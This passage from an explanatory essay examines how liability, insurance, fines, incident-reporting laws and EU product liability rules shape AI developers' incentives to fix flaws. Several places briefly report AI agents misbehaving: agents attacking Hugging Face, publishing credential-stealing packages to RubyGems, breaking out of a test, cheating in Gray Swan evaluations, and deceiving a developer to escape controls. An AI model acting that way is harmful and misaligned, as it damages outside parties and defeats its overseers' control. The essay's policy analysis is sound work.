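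| Arrangement | What the developer expects to save by fixing the flaw | Decision on a $0.5bn fix |
|---|---|---|
| It pays only after a disaster, up to $100bn | $0.1bn | Refuse |
| It must also buy insurance for the next $500bn of harm | $0.6bn | Pay |
| It also faces a $5bn fine for a near miss, which has a 10% chance of happening | $0.6bn | Pay |

With insurance, fixing the flaw lowers the developer's premium, because the insurer expects to pay out $0.5 billion if the flaw remains and nothing if it does not. This works only if the insurer could pay $500 billion and can tell whether the developer has fixed the flaw. The fine avoids both problems because the developer can afford it, but the regulator has to learn about near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

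The example gives the developer's managers too much credit by assuming they know the probabilities. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-thousand risk from a few incidents, so a manager who doubts the estimate can treat the risk as zero.

### Customers, insurers and public defences

Customers who give AI more important work will need it to be more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws, its owner would shut it down long before giving it control of a factory. Such trials can catch faults that appear early and harm the customer. They do less to protect outsiders. Gray Swan's results also show that agents that often cheat can still reach the market.

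Contracts can also move the cost of a failure away from the company best able to fix it. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses that its AI agent causes. Customers who understand this term may choose another bank, but those who don't will give JPMorgan little reason to improve the agent.

An insurer has a direct interest in fewer failures and can charge careless companies more if it can identify them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists insurance pricing among the uses of incident reports. Without such data, careful and careless developers may pay the same premium. Insurers may also decline to cover AI at all. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a German press release aimed at insurance brokers, warns that new liability rules may leave gaps in businesses' existing policies.

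Governments can reduce harm without changing how developers behave. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan prefer strengthening the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids to restricting which models companies may release. These defences work whoever built the AI and impose no costs on AI companies, so they give developers no new incentive to fix flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the US government has done little to build such defences.

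### Duties to report incidents

A duty to report raises q because the authorities learn of failures that only the company would otherwise know about. In early December 2026, only some of the relevant laws were in force.

| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | Term it could raise |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: reports of serious incidents from developers of the most capable general models | In force | q |
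| EU AI Act: main duties for high-risk systems | Start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | q and L |
| California's SB 53: reports of critical safety incidents | In force | q |
| EU product liability directive | Covers products first sold or used from 9 December 2026 | q and L |
| EU AI liability directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | None |

*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) is the source for the later date for some high-risk systems. It also reports that the Act's duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned.

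OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the European authorities, but the law may not have required it to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Property here seems to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged none. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, but the guidelines do not bind companies or courts.

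OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages in May 2026. Some of the packages tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. The company has not said whether it told the Commission about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. It is uncertain whether the Act covers a model that a developer uses only internally. The case for reporting the Hugging Face attack was easier to make because a released OpenAI model also took part.

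California's law has a higher threshold. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if it kills or injures someone. Another category covers harm starting at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The last category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk, which the developer has to judge. A developer whose agent broke out of a test and attacked another company might therefore not have to report it.

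California's governor has ordered officials to recommend changes, including a definition that would cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face. The Institute for Law & AI proposes that developers report such events whether or not anyone is hurt, along with near misses. It also wants the state to be able to compel testimony. Finally, it wants developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, because otherwise a developer could avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

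Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines. Few of these systems try both to learn from failures and to punish them, because people report less willingly to an agency that may fine them. Aviation handles this by keeping several reporting channels. The US regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for groups such as pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, and one study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached its reporting systems. AI regulators could similarly protect companies that report failures promptly and penalise those that conceal them.

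### Liability for software in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, so injured people do not have to prove that its maker was careless. The families suing OpenAI in California still have to convince a court that software is a product. The EU rules cover products first sold or put into use after 8 December 2026, and earlier ones stay under the old law.

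Several provisions make hidden faults easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when one seems likely but the technology is too complex for the claimant to prove it. The company may try to rebut the presumption, which would be easier if it had tested its product well and kept the records. This gives it a reason to keep them.

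The directive also encourages companies to keep correcting a product after they sell it. Normally a company can escape liability by showing that a defect probably appeared after the sale. It cannot do so if the defect came from its own software update or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. It still has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but it cannot use that defence merely because it chose not to look for the defect.

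Victims can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. They cannot claim for financial loss alone. A teenager harmed by a chatbot might have a case, but an applicant rejected by faulty software would not, nor would a customer whose AI agent made a bad purchase.

The effect also depends on national laws, and some are late. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) reported that the German parliament had scheduled its vote for 8 October. Germany's new law applies from 9 December. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

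In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI more generally, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026, but centre-right members replied that the AI Act was enough. Altman has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. According to Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, part of the debate is who should be responsible for harm that AI agents cause during testing, before they go on sale.

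None of these rules removes the limit on what a company can pay. If a liable company is insolvent, the product liability directive allows but does not require governments to compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without public money. In the trillion-dollar example, such a scheme would help the victims, but the developer would still refuse the fix unless it had to pay into the scheme in advance according to the risk.
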